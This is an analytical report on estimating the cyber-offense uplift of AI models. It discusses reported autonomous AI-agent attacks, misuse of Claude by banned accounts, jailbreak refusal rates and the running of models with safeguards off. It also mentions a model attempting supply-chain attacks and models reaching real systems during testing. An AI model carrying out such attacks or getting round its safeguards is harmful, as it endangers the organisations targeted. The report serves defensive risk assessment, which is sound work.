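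In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes one six months later, in which a system of several AI agents attacked Taiwanese government infrastructure with minimal human steering. The Israeli security company Dream disclosed the campaign, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident. The degree of autonomy is harder to confirm, because a defender sees the commands that arrive but not who or what chose them.

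A fully autonomous attack is not necessarily high-level. Anthropic found that people had directed every step in several of the most serious breaches it investigated.

### Why counting techniques missed the most dangerous attacker

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for what distinguishes the most dangerous users. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, 35 for what the model and its interface could contribute, and 30 for the actual or potential impact.

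The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation (0.27²). Technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, after the researchers removed it from the score. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

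GTG-1002 stood out for its orchestration software, which let Claude carry the results of one stage into the next and decide what to try, with little human input. Lateral movement between machines in a network was the best single marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used AI for this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The analysis is partly circular because the score gives extra points for interfaces that can automate actions. It also covers only banned accounts, and leaving out users who did nothing harmful can make a correlation look weaker than it is among all users. The result is good evidence that technique counts rank known attackers badly, but it doesn't prove that skill is unimportant.

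A simple model shows why a list of skills can mislead. Suppose an attack has *n* stages, each with a chance *p* of success, and the attacker makes proper use of one stage's results in the next with probability *h*. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*^*n* × *h*^(*n* − 1).

With ten stages and a *p* of 90%, an attacker succeeds about 22% of the time if *h* is 95% and 1.4% of the time if *h* is 70%. The attacker with the higher *h* is about 16 times as likely to succeed, even though both would score the same on a checklist of skills.

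The same weakness affects any scale that rates skills one at a time, including a set of CTF scores sorted by category. RAND's levels partly avoid it because they compare an operation with a whole team, whose members coordinate their work. An evaluator who scores people, expertise and budget separately can still miss that coordination. Orchestration should therefore be listed as a separate component, with results from cyber ranges as the main evidence.

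### Which attacks become known

A developer can see only what its own users do. Anthropic can't see attacks run on other companies' models, and an attacker with an open-weight model can work entirely offline. Anthropic also says it chose its published cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

Attack cases also lag behind tests of new models. The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no cyberattacks that used its stronger Mythos-class models. We can use these cases to check an estimate for the models attackers used, but not one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

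Luck plays a large part in what outsiders learn about attacks. According to OALABS, quoted in Tiberium's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the beginner's case surfaced because he had been using someone else's server and its owner copied his files before cleaning the machine. Researchers likewise understood the Mexican breach only after recovering material from the attacker's servers. More careful attackers leave less behind, so the public record probably overrepresents careless ones and makes AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are.

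Even a complete record wouldn't show how much AI had contributed to attacks. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state groups use AI, but could not say whether it had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. A rise in reported attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing. Its contribution to the theft of data and logins appeared limited and probably secondary to other causes, although some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it.

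### The Binance theft

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how little the presence of AI can reveal about its effect. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the sequence:

- In June, an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered tool.
- In September, a software engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job that didn't exist. The process included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive.
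- On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they moved the money. They emptied 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes.

Binance froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, also lists the AI tool among the steps that led to the theft. The tool was Binance's own (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026), so its use doesn't show that the attackers had capable AI themselves.

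RAND's scores suggest that the attackers could have succeeded without AI. RAND gives social engineering and expanding access inside a network its top score from OC3 upwards, so a group at that level could probably have managed those steps in 2024. If the FBI is right, the attackers started at OC4 or above. So the theft, though large, is poor evidence that AI raised anyone's level.

The tool may still have saved the attackers time or helped them avoid notice. If so, it probably helped because of its position inside Binance, and an evaluation of the attackers' own AI would not have measured that advantage.

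### When a predicted attack doesn't appear

Suppose an evaluator predicts that a new model will let OC2 attackers carry out OC3 operations, and a year passes without a known case. How much this counts against the prediction depends on how many cases should have become public. If the prediction implies *N* attacks a year, defenders detect a share *d* of them, and investigators recognise and publish AI's role in a share *r* of those, the expected number of public cases is *N* × *d* × *r*. If the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing none is about

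e^(−*Ndr*).

The table uses invented figures, with 20 predicted attacks and an *r* of 20%. The last column assumes that the prediction had a 50% chance of being right at the start of the year and that there would be no such attacks if it were wrong.

| Type of attack | Share detected | Expected public cases | Chance of seeing none | Chance that the prediction is right after a year without cases |
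|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 50% | 2 | 14% | 12% |
| Espionage | 5% | 0.2 | 82% | 45% |

A year without reported cases is fairly strong evidence against the ransomware prediction, because victims notice when their files become unusable, but it hardly affects the espionage prediction. Defenders can therefore learn least from a lack of reported cases at OC4 and OC5, where most attacks never become public.

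A lack of attacks also would not prove that the model lacked the ability. Attackers may have had no access to it, failed to get past its safeguards or held back for fear of retaliation. A lack of attacks is the strongest evidence of inability when anyone has been able to run the model for many months and the predicted attack is hard to hide. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only in November 2026, so a first month without attacks is very weak evidence of what attackers will do with it.

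## A full translation worked from one result

This section works through a full translation of GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy, chosen because the result is recent and the test conditions are public. AISI did not assign the model an operational capacity (OC) level. The levels below are this reference's own, and several of the numbers are guesses that a better-informed planner should replace.

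### The claim and the test conditions

The limited uplift claim is that a broadly capable professional working alone (OC2) and running GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards can do the technical work of an OC3 team in taking over a company's network.

AISI did not test this directly. The model attacked alone, so the claim holds only if the professional can supply whatever else an attack needs. According to Thesis9, AISI treats the result as evidence for the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about complete attacks. That part does not specify who the attacker is.

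GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. Its safeguards were off, the network had no response team, and the model started with what amounted to a foothold. Thesis9 adds that AISI tested a pre-release version, which may differ from the public one. The models solved the range the first time AISI used it, so they are unlikely to have learned the solution in training.

### The six components

The table's last column gives the lowest level at which a human team would have enough of each component to do what the model did. The human figures use the earlier guess that Zero Energy would take skilled people about 500 hours.

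| Component | What the test showed | What it left untested | Level from this row alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Original research on protocols, operating systems and cryptography | Choosing a target, deceiving people, hiding from defenders | OC3 |
| Labour | One model did all the work, perhaps 500 hours for people | How long people would really need | OC3 |
| Time | A median of 15.4 hours, compared with about three months for one person | Keeping access for months | OC3 |
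| Budget | A median of $168, compared with about $30,000 for people | Setup, supervision and the cost of getting in | OC3 |
| Infrastructure | Nothing, since the range supplied the attacking machine | Servers for directing an attack and hiding its origin | None |
| Access | No login, but a router fault opened a way to internal systems | Getting in from outside, and access that a state builds up over decades | None |

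The expertise rating is capped at OC3 because RAND's OC4 team also has experience in human intelligence and physical operations, which a simulated network can't test. The model's skill within cybersecurity may be higher than OC3. Zorz reports that the model's work drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, a combination of skills that few individual professionals have.

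The OC3 entries for labour, time and budget are weaker evidence than they look, because all three depend on the same guess of five hundred hours. That is about twice what an OC2 professional has, but only a tenth of the low end of OC3. The entries therefore show only that the work is too much for one professional in several weeks, not that it would take ten people several months.

### Combining the components

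The two combining rules are for rating a whole attacker, so the row that the test left blank has to be filled in using the professional's own infrastructure. Access is left out because Nevo and colleagues define outside attackers from OC1 to OC3 as having none. The other four components stay at OC3.

| The attacker's infrastructure | Weakest-component rule | Average, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| None (OC1) | OC1 | 2.6, so OC2 |
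| Personal equipment (OC2) | OC2 | 2.8, so OC2 |
| Major attack infrastructure (OC3) | OC3 | 3.0, so OC3 |

All three rows have the same test result, but the level rises from OC1 to OC3 because of a factor AISI did not measure.

An OC2 professional has personal equipment, so the attacker as a whole rates OC2 under both rules. The professional could try to raise that rating by renting servers, since a $168 run leaves most of a $10,000 budget unspent. But RAND's OC3 groups start with major infrastructure already in place, and building it without leaving a trail takes time and practice. It is safer to rate the attacker at OC2 and claim OC3 only for the technical work.

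### Which attack vectors the tests cover

RAND's levels describe more than the technical work. The next table compares RAND's nine categories of attack vector with the public tests by AISI, Irregular and OpenAI, including tests of other models.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Coverage | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Covered | ExploitBench for known flaws, FrontierCyber for single zero-days, OpenAI's Linux search for larger numbers |
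| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Partly | Stolen logins in the ranges, simulated employees in CyScenarioBench |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Partly | Zero Energy, cryptography CTFs |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Partly | AISI's search of its own cloud |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Partly | Sandbox Bench, which imitates parts of OpenAI's systems |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Not at all | None |
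| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Not at all | None |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Partly | The software build system in The Last Ones |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Not at all | None |

"Partly" can mean very little. In the supply chain row, the build system belongs to the company under attack, whereas RAND's vectors concern that company's suppliers. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a closer case, but an attempt during a test doesn't give a success rate. In the credentials row, a simulated employee may be much easier or harder to deceive than a real one.

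The three categories that no test covers contain 15 of the 38 vectors. At OC2, RAND gives all of them its lowest score except planting a portable device such as a USB stick. At OC4, it scores all of them above the minimum except a military takeover. So even perfect results on every existing test would not cover most of the attacks that a state can attempt but a lone professional can't.

The Zero Energy result may show capability above OC3 in one category. The models used the router fault to reach the domain controllers, the servers that check logins on a Windows network. RAND gives an OC3 attacker a 20–40% chance of exploiting flaws in the encryption, authentication or code of an access control system, and an OC4 attacker 40–60%. If the models broke the login system itself, as their use of cryptography and protocol analysis suggests, they did better than RAND expected of a criminal syndicate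 in 2024. That would be a strong vector claim about a few cells of RAND's table.

### Correcting for the test conditions

A defender also wants to know how likely such an attack is to succeed outside the range. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, a common estimate of the success rate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

which avoids treating an unbroken run of successes as certainty. Twelve out of twelve gives 13/14, or about 93%.

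The first correction is for the starting position, because a real attacker has to get a foothold. RAND gives an OC2 attacker a 40–60% chance with exposed login details and 60–80% with social engineering. Those figures are for an average technology company, and Zero Energy's imaginary company is probably better protected, so 50% seems a reasonable guess. The estimate falls to 0.93 × 0.50 ≈ 46%.

The next adjustment is for the response team, which the evaluation didn't include. The closest published figure is Irregular's 52% for GPT-6 Astra on evasion tasks. It is a poor substitute because it comes from the older model, and because an average score on separate tasks isn't the chance of staying unnoticed through a whole attack. If defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the estimate falls to about 23%.

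Switching off the safeguards changes who can attack more than it changes how well an attack goes. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If every request had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about twelve tries on average for each answer (1 / 0.085), and a long run of refusals might draw attention to the account. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests. Only approved security users can use a more permissive version, and OpenAI monitors them too.

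The 23% estimate is more useful with unrestricted access as a stated condition than multiplied by the share of OC2 attackers who can get that access. That share is unknown and could change suddenly if someone stole the weights or found a reliable jailbreak.

The last correction raises the estimate, because an attacker may have a larger budget than AISI allowed or may guide the model personally. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit on its earlier ranges. However, GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded in every Zero Energy run, so extra tokens can hardly improve that part of the attack. Money and human help would matter more for getting in and staying unnoticed. If they raised the chance of getting in to 70% and the chance of staying unnoticed to 60%, the estimate would be 0.93 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 39%.

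| Correction | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| None (success on the range) | 93% |
| Attacker must first get in | 46% |
| A response team stops half the attacks | 23% |
| Safeguards | 23%, for attackers with unrestricted access only |
| Larger budget and human help | Up to 39% |

Both 23% and 39% are a 2 on RAND's feasibility scale. For comparison, Murray and colleagues' estimates imply that OC3 ransomware groups without AI have about a 12% chance of getting as far as moving between machines. The professional with Astra seems to do better than that, but each of those groups makes about 200 attempts a year and can't spend long on any one company. An OC3 team that spent months on a single target would presumably do much better than 12%.

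### Checks against real software and real attacks

OpenAI's 948 working Linux exploits, found by a variant of the older GPT-6 Astra, support the OC3 entry for expertise. They all require an account on the machine, so they make the middle of the attack more believable but don't change the 50% chance of getting in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra never broke into a fully hardened target, which is a reason for some caution.

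Defenders are also removing flaws quickly. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux project patched more than one thousand vulnerabilities in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Zero Energy's systems had none of the updates released from September onwards, so a company that installs updates promptly may offer attackers fewer openings than the range did.

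OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks ago, so real attacks can't yet confirm or refute an estimate for it, but incidents with other models bear on parts of the estimate. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Reusing exposed credentials is therefore a plausible way for a model to gain a foothold, but there are too few incidents to show how often it would work.

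The best evidence about current attackers comes from *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC has seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, in several sectors. The attackers use agent software made for authorised security testing, which they run on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and the NCSC found that the tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

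That pattern fits a growing number of OC1 and OC2 operations better than a step up to OC3. It also matches the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. The attackers in these cases probably had weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the evidence doesn't rule out OC3 for the technical work, but it is a good reason to keep OC2 in the range.

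### Changing two assumptions

The two guesses that matter most are how long Zero Energy would take people and how often a response team would stop the attack. The table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption | Technical components at OC3 | Chance of a takeover | Feasibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, before any extra budget or human help | 4 of 4 | 23% | 2 |
| People would need 100 hours, not 500 | 1 of 4 | 23% | 2 |
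| Defenders stop only 10% of attacks | 4 of 4 | 42% | 3 |
| Defenders stop 90% of attacks | 4 of 4 | 5% | 1 |

If the range would take a professional 100 hours, labour, time and budget all drop to OC2, and only expertise supports a rating of OC3. Labour stays at OC2 up to about 240 hours, the most that an OC2 professional has. AISI or anyone else with access to the range could settle the number of hours by timing a few professionals on it.

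Defenders' success doesn't affect the capacity level, but it changes the chance of a takeover more than eightfold. A company with nobody watching its network at night should plan with the higher figure. The lower figure may be hard to sustain if attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief whom Martin quotes, expects automated defences to struggle to keep pace.

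### The model statement

The estimate needs an expiry date because the access condition may soon stop mattering. According to AISI, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind by July 2026. GPT-6 Astra, from about September 2026, also solved Zero Energy. If the recent gap holds, anyone could download a model of similar ability between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that larger jumps may take longer to copy, so 1 March 2027 is a sensible review date.

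The full statement would then read:

> One broadly capable professional (OC2) who can run GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards can do technical work at OC2 to OC3 level against an on-premises company network with good standard security. This covers exploiting software flaws, misusing logins, gaining extra privileges and exploiting configuration mistakes, all from an existing foothold. It does not cover deceiving staff, recruiting insiders, physical access or evading a response team. Confidence is about 65%, and the estimate expires on 1 March 2027, or sooner if an open-weight model solves Zero Energy.

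The 65% is a judgement, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The model may do worse against companies that rely on cloud services, or it may be more capable than the range could show, especially against login systems.

The statement leaves out the 23% because two of the three numbers used to calculate it are guesses. A planner who knows how well their own company detects intruders can put in a better figure and calculate the chance for that company. They can't do this with a general warning to all organisations, such as NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

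### What "this model is OC4" hides

Someone could arrive at the one-line version without being careless. RAND considers a large stock of zero-days likely to work only from OC4 upwards, and the Linux search produced hundreds of exploits. But that is a claim about one vector, and "this model is OC4" turns it into a claim about everything a hundred-person state operation can do. The short form also hides:

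- who the attacker is, and what infrastructure they have
- whether they can get the model without its safeguards
- the foothold that the range supplied
- the absence of anyone trying to stop the attack
- the 15 attack vectors that no test covers
- the guess about human working time
- the date after which the estimate is too old to use

These omissions could cost a defender money. A company that reads "OC4" and follows RAND's pairing of attackers with defences would plan for SL4, which adds protection against armed break-ins and spies who apply for jobs. Nothing in the Zero Energy result makes either threat more likely. A company that read the longer statement would instead plan for faster updates, tighter control of logins and people who watch the network.
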